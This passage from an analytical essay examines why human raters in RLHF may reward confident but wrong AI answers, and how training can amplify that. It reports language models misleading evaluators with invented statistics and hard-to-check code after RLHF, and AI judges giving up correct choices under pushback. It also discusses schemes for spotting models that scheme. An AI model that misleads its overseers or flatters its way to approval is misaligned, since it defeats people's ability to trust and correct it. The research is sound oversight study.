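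Several working conditions in annotation could encourage raters to agree, but there is better evidence that these conditions exist than that they have this effect.

Some rating tasks require raters to give an answer. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion by a language model, required 40 annotators to say whether they agreed with each message and which of two messages was more likely to change somebody's mind before they could go on to the next page. Google reportedly introduced a similar rule for contractors who rated answers from Gemini, its AI model. According to a TechCrunch report relayed in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (December 2024), the contractors were previously told to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Under the new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying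 that they didn't know the field. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms".

Raters who can't skip a question might guess at random instead of agreeing, so it is an inference that forced choice leads to acquiescence. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys shifts the answers dramatically. This makes the option an obvious remedy, but it doesn't show which way raters lean without one. In two datasets of people's judgements about AI, they also found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers therefore did more than add noise, though people can be inconsistent because they are careless or interpret the question differently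 each time.

Pay could matter too, because raters often depend on their clients' approval for future work. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited annotators through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95%. Annotators who need to protect their approval rate have a reason not to complain about a confusing task. They may also be more agreeable about the answers they rate, but that is also an inference.

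Paying people for accuracy doesn't necessarily stop them from conforming. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people identified suspects after hearing two actors give wrong answers. A reward for correct answers cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 online workers the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and the workers followed the majority more often when they could earn money for being right. Following others is sensible for someone who doesn't know the answer, so a rater paid for accuracy on questions she can't judge also has a reason to look for someone to follow.

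A third possible cause is quality control. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data usually has no "true label" to check a rater's work against, because people may legitimately prefer different answers. Agreement with other raters is a convenient substitute. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for an earlier model OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with one another at a high rate (76%).

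Suppose that 80% of lay raters prefer the confident wrong answer about the handrail to the hesitant correct one. Two lay raters then agree with each other on 68% of such pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A lawyer who always picks the correct answer agrees with a lay rater on only 20%, so a check against other raters would flag her as unreliable, even if nobody felt pressure to agree. Raters who know about the check also have a reason to choose what they expect others to choose, which favours features that everyone can see. Checking raters against experts would avoid the problem, and Menick and colleagues did something similar with a "super group" of annotators who agreed with experts.

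Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress at work changes which answers raters reward. Colleagues under the same conditions might shift in the same direction, so averaging their ratings would not remove the bias and checking for agreement would not reveal it. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less from preference ranking.

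Raters may also feel social pressure from the AI system itself. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. Participants rated the computer more favourably when they answered on that computer than when they used another computer or paper. Heyselaar did not find this politeness towards desktop computers in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023). A chatbot that writes fluent, friendly prose resembles a social partner more than a 1990s desktop computer does, but raters usually judge its answers on a separate form. The effect seems most likely when people rate the system in the same window where they talk to it.

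### What annotators did when Wu swapped their choices

Wu's study comes closer to real annotation work. It adapts an experiment on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly replace the option a person chose and see whether the person notices. In the original experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive and then handed them the other photograph. People objected to only 13% of the swaps, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

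Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public preference dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. After some of the choices, participants saw a single response on a new page, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify choosing it. Four times per participant, it was the response they had rejected. The page did not include the other response for comparison.

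Participants let 182 of the 200 swaps (91%) pass without objecting, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. But far fewer than 91% of the justifications defended the wrong response.

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Drew on the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Drew on the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to trace to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

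Language models sorted the justifications into these groups, and Wu reports a manual check of the first round. One participant preferred an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. Shortly afterwards, Wu's page showed the other answer, which falsely said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". The cause is unclear.

Participants may not have read the second page carefully, so the 91% may overstate how readily people go along with what they read on a screen. The 69 justifications that matched the original choice fit this explanation, since someone writing from memory can produce one without looking at the text. Weak preferences are another likely cause. If two responses seem about equally good, a person may forget which she picked, or not care. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time,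 so many of the choices were probably close.

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran two experiments that measured the pupils of 64 people as they chose between photographs. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and they widened after swaps whether or not the participant reported the swap. The researchers conclude that people often detect the change but hesitate to mention it, for cognitive or social reasons. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants objected at once to only 27 of 160 swaps, but 24 of the 32 participants had reported some manipulation by the end, when the researchers asked about problems. In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the manipulation afterwards but had not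 objected to any swap when it happened.

A participant who suspected a swap but said nothing might have been acquiescing. But she would have been going along with the researcher's account of what she chose, which is different from approving an AI system's explanation because approval seems expected. Or she might have thought she had clicked the wrong button. Wu didn't vary the social pressure on participants, so the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

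In ordinary annotation, the rater's choice is already in the dataset before anyone asks her to justify it, and no one swaps it, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. Wu argues that it makes no difference to training whether an annotator misses a swap or notices it and says nothing, since the label is corrupted either way. That would be true if a developer's system had mixed up the answers. Wu's findings do weaken the case for treating written justifications as proof that a rater had good reasons, because those written after unnoticed swaps matched genuine ones in length and timing.

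### Pressure on AI judges

Wu applied explicit pressure to language models acting as judges in place of human raters. Fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each compared 200 pairs of responses and gave reasons for their choices. In one condition, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the response it had actually rejected. Nine models accepted this claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases. Some models seem to have relied on rereading their own reasons to reject the claim. When Wu had them state only a choice at first, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

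In another condition, Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. Wu left out the other two because a coding error had added a false claim about their choice. So models that could reliably say what they had chosen still gave up their choice when someone disagreed. Giving way in nine cases out of ten is far more than one unexplained opinion justifies, although changing one's mind is not always a mistake when the question is which of two responses people prefer, since an objection is evidence of somebody's preference. Several of these models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may behave differently.

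Wu's human participants never faced this condition. A comparable test would show randomly selected raters a message saying that the client prefers one of the answers, and would include pairs where the correct answer is known. To separate acquiescence from deference, some raters could give their verdicts privately and others to the client. No known experiment isolates social pressure on human raters in this way.

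### Swapped labels and the reward model

In the last experiment, Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion, both small by current standards. Both used the same public dataset, with between 10% and 50% of the labels randomly reversed. The main outcome was the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Wu estimates that this gap halves when about 16% of the labels are wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

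Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, hardly changed. It fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 when 30% were. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Suppose raters would choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, which means A's score is about 2.2 higher. If 16% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or about 77%, of the recorded comparisons, and its lead shrinks to about 1.2. A still scores higher, so accuracy, which ignores the size of the lead, stays the same. In theory, A stays ahead until half of the labels are wrong.

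A reward model with a halved signal can therefore still be useful, but it is less dependable than this calculation suggests. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about 11% of test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on the original labels. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. As the share of reversed labels rose, the uncorrupted reward model scored the chosen responses lower, and at 50% it scored them no higher than random picks. The corrupted models' own scores for the chosen responses still rose when there were more responses to choose from. The model trained on 50% reversed labels also tended to score longer responses higher, although its labels contained no usable information about quality.

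Wu found that errors almost destroyed the signal when they reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, but left it largely intact when they reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. Wu expects human errors to cluster in close comparisons, but tested only the AI judges for a link between weak preferences and accepting a false claim.

Reversing labels at random also poorly imitates acquiescence, or any other error that raters share. Wu could see the damage because the test labels stayed the same while the training labels changed. But a developer's test labels usually come from the same kind of rater as the training labels. If both sets of raters prefer the confident wrong answer about the handrail, a reward model that learns this preference will count as accurate.

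## Wishful thinking and confirmation bias when checking an answer

A rater with twenty minutes and a web browser can check the handrail answer against Rule 407 instead of judging it by its tone. The rule is short and easy to find online, and it includes the exception for disputes about control. Whether she finds the exception, and how she interprets it, depends partly on what she expects and wants.

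Suppose a rater expects the system to be right. She searches for "repairs after an accident inadmissible", reads three pages confirming that a repair can't prove negligence, and stops without looking for anything that could show the answer to be false. She is now more confident than when she started. This is an example of confirmation bias, in which a belief shapes how a person searches for evidence and how much weight she gives to what she finds.

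Suppose instead that she rents out flats and hopes courts keep this kind of evidence out. Wishful thinking is letting a wish shape a belief, and she would be doing it if her hope made the answer seem more likely before she had looked anything up. Motivated reasoning is the broader term for reasoning that serves a goal other than accuracy. She would be doing that if she accepted the three pages at once but, on finding the exception, looked for reasons it couldn't apply to staircases.

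The difference between wishful thinking and confirmation bias matters when choosing raters. A developer could avoid the landlord's wishful thinking by hiring someone who owns no property, but the new rater may still expect the system to be right. Telling the landlord that the system is often wrong might change what she searches for without changing the answer she hopes for. The two biases can also combine, when a person believes something because she hopes it is true and then searches in a way that confirms it.

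### The evidence for wishful thinking

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people want to be able to justify their conclusions to a neutral observer, so they reach the one they hope for only if they can find enough support for it. If she is right, an AI system's explanation could make wishful conclusions easier to reach, because it gives a hopeful reader a ready-made justification.

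Wishes can also affect how long people keep checking. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez gave students a strip of ordinary yellow paper and told them it would test their saliva for an enzyme. The strip never changed colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip was bad news took longer to accept the result, and retested themselves more often, than students who thought it was good news. A rater who likes an answer might likewise stop checking it too soon.

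There is less evidence that wanting something makes people think it more probable. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews the experiments. Much of the support came from one kind of task, in which people predicted whether the next card from a deck would be a marked one. They predicted the marked card more often when it would win them something. When researchers asked for probabilities instead of predictions, the effect was much harder to find.

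Some experiments found no wishful thinking. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Bar-Hillel and Budescu had people estimate the chance of drawing a particular colour at random. The estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. With Amar, they later seemed to find an effect in *Predicting World Cup Results* (2008). People who would earn money if a certain football team won its next match rated its chances higher than people who would earn money if its opponent won. But the gap was just as large when the researchers offered no money and only said that they were interested in the team, so drawing attention to a team may have been enough to raise the estimates.

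In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) suggested an explanation for the card results: people may be realistic about the odds but guess in the direction they prefer when they have to guess. That habit would be fairly harmless in a card game but could matter more in a rating task, where the form records only a choice. If a rater can't tell two answers apart but would like one of them to be true, a biased guess has the same effect on the dataset as a biased belief.

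These experiments concern cards, beads and football, and the stakes were small. They make it plausible that a rater's hopes influence when she stops checking and which way she decides if the evidence is evenly balanced. They are much weaker support for the idea that she comes to believe whatever she hopes is true.

### Twenty minutes of research

The evidence for confirmation bias in people who check AI answers is better. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 48 questions each to 106 freelancers in the UK over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Each had two possible answers, and the researchers worded the questions so that pasting them into a search engine wouldn't turn up the solution.

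Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and revised their estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without chatbots, and gave a last estimate. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

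About half the participants also received six research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer. Recchia and colleagues report that, for a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the first suggestions were to look up the exact meanings of the verbs for crying and screaming.

| How participants worked | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's answer, then searched | 74% | 4 points |
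| Read the model's answer and its research questions, then searched | 73% | 6 points |
| Searched without any AI help (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

Participants each spent about 16 hours on research over the whole experiment, but were no more accurate than if they had approved every answer, which would have scored 75%.

More worryingly, Recchia and colleagues found that participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The odds they gave the model's answer increased about twice as much when it was right, so they had picked up some useful information. But that information only slowed the rise in their confidence in wrong answers.

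Participants also explained their reasoning in writing. Many became more confident because they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the model. On a legal question, one participant relied little on their own research and deferred to the AI system because it was usually right, writing "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

It can be reasonable for a rater to become more confident in an answer after looking for errors and finding none. Suppose she is 75% sure of an answer, and her research would expose three in ten wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, she should become about 81% sure, because she might have found an error if the answer were wrong. This holds even when the answer is wrong, since she can't know that.

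This can't fully explain the results, though, because Recchia and colleagues averaged over all the wrong answers. In the example, the rater's confidence rises a little for seven wrong answers in ten and falls sharply for the other three. The researchers measured confidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and treated probabilities below 1% as 1%. On that scale, her seven rises are about 0.36 each and her three falls about 5.7 each, so her confidence falls by roughly 1.5 on average. More generally, someone who weighs evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in false answers, measured this way, but the participants gained confidence.

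Confirmation bias would produce that pattern, and the researchers suspect that it did, with people becoming more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, including true claims that did not settle the question. In the handrail case, a rater could verify every claim about negligence in the explanation and still not find the exception.

Alternatively, the web pages may have been misleading. A short summary of Rule 407 that omits the exception would push even an unbiased reader towards the wrong answer. Comparing the two main groups can't separate these explanations, because everyone in them saw the model's answer before searching. Randomly choosing who sees the answer before searching would help separate them. In practice, requiring raters to commit to a view before reading the model's answer could also help.

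The 10 people who worked without AI help had about the same average accuracy as those who had it. But Recchia and colleagues report that two of the 10 scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answers may have pulled people towards the model's accuracy, helping the weakest and holding back the strongest. Ten people are too few to be sure, and the researchers did not assign them to this group at random.

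### Why the guidance did not help

The research questions were meant to direct people towards the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues report that participants with the questions moved as far towards the model's wrong answers as the other group did, but less far towards its correct ones. The questions therefore seem to have made people more doubtful of the model's correct answers but not of its wrong ones.

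The researchers ran the experiment in two waves. In the first, with 67 people, the group with guidance was slightly but significantly less accurate, at 72% compared with 74%. In the second, with 39 people, there was no significant difference. Recchia and colleagues had improved the instructions by then and offered $15 for each correct answer, so it is hard to say whether these changes affected the result or the group was too small to show a difference. Participants still became more confident in wrong answers despite the bonus, which fits confirmation bias better than laziness because they had a good reason to look for errors.

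Poor guidance was part of the problem. Experts judged that, of the six research questions given for each of the 12 wrong answers, an average of 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the correct answer. Among the questions the model had labelled as high priority, the figure was 55%. A model that can't identify its own error may not be able to direct someone else to it. Current models could probably write better research questions, but they would also make subtler errors, and the experiment can't show which change would matter more.

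Recchia and colleagues tested two simple scalable oversight methods on questions with only two possible answers. They observed strong confirmation bias, but they say it might not appear with better methods or expert judges, and they don't claim to have shown that scalable oversight fails.

Recchia and colleagues had tried a different method in a preliminary experiment with 192 people. Each participant talked to GPT-3.5 about four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments did better than the others on questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the benefit was not significant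 in the planned test.

Some participants found errors by questioning the model. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the correct answer. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its answers, combined useful information from different questions, or both. Indirect checks like these count against the first premise, about surface cues, but they work only if the model's mistakes come with contradictions. The researchers doubt that these checks would work on a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

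### What the earlier success may have measured

The preliminary experiment was partly an attempt to understand a more encouraging result. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an experimental design for tasks that specialists can do but unaided laypeople and current AI systems can't. In a first test, led by Samuel Bowman, people who could talk to an unreliable model outperformed both the model and people working alone. That looked like evidence that laypeople can get good answers from a system without fully trusting it.

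Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked at how people had checked the model's answers. On the part of the test that used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one, and they did best when they sent none. This suggests that talking to the model may not have helped them catch its errors. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

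The researchers therefore suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. For example, suppose a person knows 30% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, while the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Alone, she scores 47.5%. If she answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the others, she scores 82.5%. This is higher than either scores alone, even though she catches none of the model's mistakes on the 70% of questions she doesn't know.

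The advantage shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the same strategy gives 98.6%, and the gain disappears if the model is already right wherever she knows the answer. But the remaining errors would be the ones she can't see.

The number of messages is only indirect evidence for this explanation. People probably talk longer about difficult questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the same correlation could have appeared even if conversation helped. The strategy also can't explain the other half of the test, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. Prior knowledge was of little use there, and the reanalysis found no link between conversation length and success. The Anthropic result may therefore reflect real skill on one task and mostly deference on the other.

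### When the evaluator hopes the answer is true

The freelancers in these experiments had no reason to care whether a Lojban translation was correct, except that some could earn money for accuracy. The experiments show what happens when people expect a model to be right. None of the experiments on AI answers described so far varied what people wanted to be true, so any claim about wishful thinking among raters is an inference from other research.

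Some evaluators clearly hope for a particular result. When a company wants to release a new model, the people who judge whether it is safe often work for the company or invented the method they are testing. In an online discussion of debate, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, wrote that if human judges are systematically biased, an oversight method can fail even if everything else about the method works. He pointed in particular to plans to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, adding that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

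This was a passing remark by someone with long experience in the field, and he offered no data. Researchers can also have the opposite wish, because finding a flaw in someone else's method is a good way to get published. According to the summary of the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, Irving thinks the companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

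Recchia and colleagues describe how hope and expectation could together bias someone who has to decide whether a powerful model is honest when it claims to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. The evaluator may already lean towards believing the model because it is usually right about other things and because the evaluator's institution may prefer good news. The researchers didn't test this, but it is a natural extension of their experiment.

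*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) makes a related argument that doesn't depend on wishful thinking. It considers a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research on how to align their successors. The paper warns that this could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

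The argument begins with the need for such a programme to estimate the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Developers want this estimate to be accurate and to show that the risk is low. An evaluator can tell from the estimate alone whether it shows low risk, but not whether it is accurate. One who is keen to go ahead could easily assume that a low-risk estimate is accurate, though Bowkis and colleagues don't make this point.

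Next, they argue that producing the estimate involves tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system real power and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine many results that may share the same mistake.

The danger of shared mistakes is easy to underestimate. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming system, and all ten find nothing wrong. If the studies are independent and the initial probability of scheming was 50%, that probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have found nothing even if the system were scheming, the probability is about 9%. Assuming independence would then understate the probability by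 a factor of more than ninety, even if every study were carefully done and honestly reported.

The third claim is that errors in automated research will be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training on people's approval removes only the mistakes they notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the system under examination that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to repeat one another's errors, reviewers will have more material to read, and some arguments may be beyond human understanding. These points are arguments rather than measurements, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch.

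A natural objection is that science has always made progress despite plenty of bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible substance that carried light, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but argue that alignment can't count on the same process, because a wrong conclusion could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. The argument depends most on this premise. Developers can still learn from weaker systems, whose misbehaviour is often obvious. Bowkis and colleagues think those lessons may not carry over to stronger systems, but someone who expects them to will find the argument much less alarming.

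They conclude that AI systems must learn to do these tasks well without relying on human approval. One option is to train them on similar tasks with checkable answers and hope the skill transfers, but nobody can confirm that it has unless they can judge the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a large question into smaller ones. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may share a mistake. They say breaking up the question can still help if people judge the parts better than the whole.

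The argument is strongest as a warning that a favourable safety assessment could be wrong in ways reviewers won't notice. It is little help in estimating how often this would happen. The problem would be smaller if one or two experiments could settle whether a system was scheming, because there would be fewer results to combine.

One response is to design oversight that tolerates some human error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which ones. One side in a debate could then overrule the judges on up to that share of questions, and the other side would win only if its argument still held. In the comments, a reader asked how anyone could measure the share of errors on questions with no known answers. Someone replied that ordinary judgements could be compared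 with those of larger expert teams that had more time. They also suggested raising the assumed share until the method stopped being useful, then lowering it slightly, which would base the figure on what was competitive rather than what was safe. They admitted that this option wasn't great. It would let the people keenest to continue the work decide how much human error their safety method had to withstand.

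## What training does with approval that does not track correctness

Ordinary RLHF does not account for raters being wrong on some questions. If the third premise is right, RLHF strengthens whatever features raters reward. Whether it also makes answers less accurate depends on how those features relate to correctness.

### How a reward model picks up a surface cue

Suppose lay raters who know a little law compare answers to legal questions, and the answers differ only in whether they are right and whether they sound confident or hedge. The raters pick the correct answer 62% of the time when both have the same tone, and the confident answer 73% of the time when both are right or both are wrong. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these preferences to half a point for correctness and one point for confidence.

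A reward model learns raters' preference for confident wording through many small adjustments. At first its scores don't depend on tone, so it predicts a 50% chance that raters will pick the confident answer over the hedged one. Fitting raises the score for confident wording each time raters pick the confident answer and lowers it each time they pick the hedged one. If raters pick the confident answer in 73 of every hundred pairs, the score settles once the model predicts 73%, because the 73 small upward adjustments then balance the 27 larger downward ones.

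If a confident wrong answer then meets a hedged correct one, as in the staircase case, the wrong answer leads by half a point.

Better raters would not necessarily stop a reward model from rewarding confidence. Suppose law professors compare pairs of answers and always pick the correct one, which is also the more confident one in 80% of the pairs. A reward model that can detect tone but can't judge the law will score the more confident answer about 1.4 points higher because that answer wins 80% of the time, even though no professor cared about tone. A reward model that could judge the law well enough could reward correctness instead.

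Tests of real reward models show a clear bias against hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which found the same bias in raters, reports that plain statements scored highest, with an average reward of 4.03. Statements with a phrase that stressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged statements averaged −1.86. Models trained with RLHF used more phrases of certainty than of doubt, while models without that training did the opposite.

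*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test of whether reward models favor confidence itself, rather than other qualities that hedged answers may lack. The researchers attached different confidence scores to identical responses. The reward models consistently gave more reward to the version with the higher confidence score, whether the dataset marked the response as chosen or rejected.

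*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one, on four collections of questions. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, this happened less than half the time. On multiple-choice versions of school maths problems, one of the larger models did so in only 26.5% of cases. Correcting for the bias against hedging raised this to 68.1% and left only three of the 20 combinations below half. The bias is therefore common in reward models, but it isn't an unavoidable result of training on preferences.

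### What penalised training does with the scores

The penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point is usually a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original. This divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model gives, and it is zero if the model hasn't changed.

The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form. Moving a little probability onto an answer gains that answer's reward and costs β × log(new probability/old probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer. If the net gain were larger for one answer than for another, moving more probability to it would improve the total. At the optimum the net gains must therefore be equal, and this gives:

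new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, we divide each result by the sum of all the results so that they add up to 100%. A small β means a weak penalty, which lets the reward change the model more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula, but its β is the inverse of this one.

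Suppose correctness earns half a point and confidence earns one point, as in the legal example, and β is 0.5. Suppose also that the starting model is right half the time but tends to sound confident when it is wrong.

| Answer | Share before | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 10% | 1.5 | 20.1 | 32.7% |
| Correct and hedged | 40% | 0.5 | 2.7 | 17.7% |
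| Wrong and confident | 40% | 1.0 | 7.4 | 48.0% |
| Wrong and hedged | 10% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.6% |

Accuracy stays at about 50%, but the share of answers that are confident rises from 50% to about 81%. Among wrong answers, that share rises from 80% to about 97%. The average reward also rises, so a developer who looked only at the reward would think the model had improved.

Accuracy barely changes in this example, even though correct answers earn extra reward, because two effects almost cancel. Training raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 40% among confident answers and from 80% to 92% among hedged ones. But it also shifts the model from hedged answers, which are mostly right, to confident answers, which are mostly wrong. If raters had given no points for confidence, accuracy would have risen to about 73%, which is 23 percentage points higher than the model reached.

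The result depends heavily on how confidence and correctness are related in the starting model. In each row of the next table, the starting model is right half the time and confident half the time, and the rewards and β stay the same.

| In the starting model, confident answers are | Accuracy | Confident answers | Confident share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 20% of the time | 50% → 50% | 50% → 81% | 80% → 97% |
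| Right 50% of the time (tone and correctness are independent) | 50% → 73% | 50% → 88% | 50% → 88% |
| Right 80% of the time | 50% → 88% | 50% → 93% | 20% → 65% |

When tone and correctness are independent, accuracy rises to 73% with or without a reward for confidence. When confident answers are usually right, the reward improves accuracy. It lowers accuracy only on questions where the model tends to sound surer when it is wrong.

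This is probably not the usual case. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured were fairly informative, so a model that matched its tone to them would be in the bottom row. But the formula applies to each question separately, and the handrail question could easily belong in the top row. The general rule about later repairs is well known and easy to state firmly. The correct answer, however, depends on an exception and on what the landlord disputes, so it tends to need phrases like "it depends" and "the judge may".

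The last column matters even when training improves accuracy. In the bottom row, four in five wrong answers had a hedge that might have warned the reader before training, but only about one in three does afterward. Suppose a rater approves 70% of confident answers and 30% of hedged ones, whether or not they are correct. Her false-positive rate rises from 38% to 56%, but the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved falls from 19% to about 7% because the model gives far fewer wrong answers. Since the false-positive rate can rise even as the model improves, anyone who reports an increase should also report the change in accuracy.

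In the first example, the strength of the penalty, β, determines whether training lowers or raises accuracy. Wrong answers start with a higher average reward than correct ones (0.8 points against 0.7) because most of them are confident. Light training, with a β of 2, therefore lowers accuracy slightly, to 49%. Heavier training, with a β of 0.25, raises it to 66% because it increasingly favours the highest-scoring answers, which are both correct and confident.

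That recovery is possible only if the model can produce correct, confident answers. Suppose that on some question it gives a hedged correct answer half the time and a confident wrong one the other half. More training then only lowers accuracy on that question, from 50% to 27% with a β of 0.5, and to 12% with a β of 0.25.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general condition that covers all these cases. Training makes a behaviour more common if, under the starting model, answers that show it have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than answers that don't. In the first example the averages are about 6.2 for correct answers and 6.1 for wrong ones, so accuracy hardly changes. Shapira and colleagues also show that the change is small if the starting model almost always or almost never behaves that way, so training does little to the accuracy of a model that already answers a question correctly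 nearly every time.

The formula describes an ideal that real training only approaches. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and may score unusual answers inaccurately, and reinforcement learning can stop well short of the optimum. The formula therefore gives the direction in which a biased reward pushes a model, but not how far a commercial model has moved.

### An experiment with human evaluators

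Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to observe the effect in people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with RLHF and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The other task used programming problems from the APPS dataset, and evaluators had about ten minutes to test a program.

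The evaluators were reasonably skilled. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired teachers, writers, editors and students through a freelancing site and kept 35 of the first 45, dropping people with very low accuracy in a training round, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 people, most of them students of computer science or electronic engineering.

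After training, the models were better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. Wen and colleagues report that the evaluators' false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. Evaluators spent about as much time on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so reduced effort alone doesn't explain the increase.

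The evaluators' comments and the answers themselves suggest that training made the model's invented evidence more persuasive, though the original model invented evidence too. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments for wrong answers were also less likely to contradict themselves, so evaluators could rely less on spotting contradictions, an indirect check that had helped participants in other experiments. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

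Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct, and those models misled people much less. The kind of training was the same and the reward was better, so this comparison fits the third premise well.

### The critique

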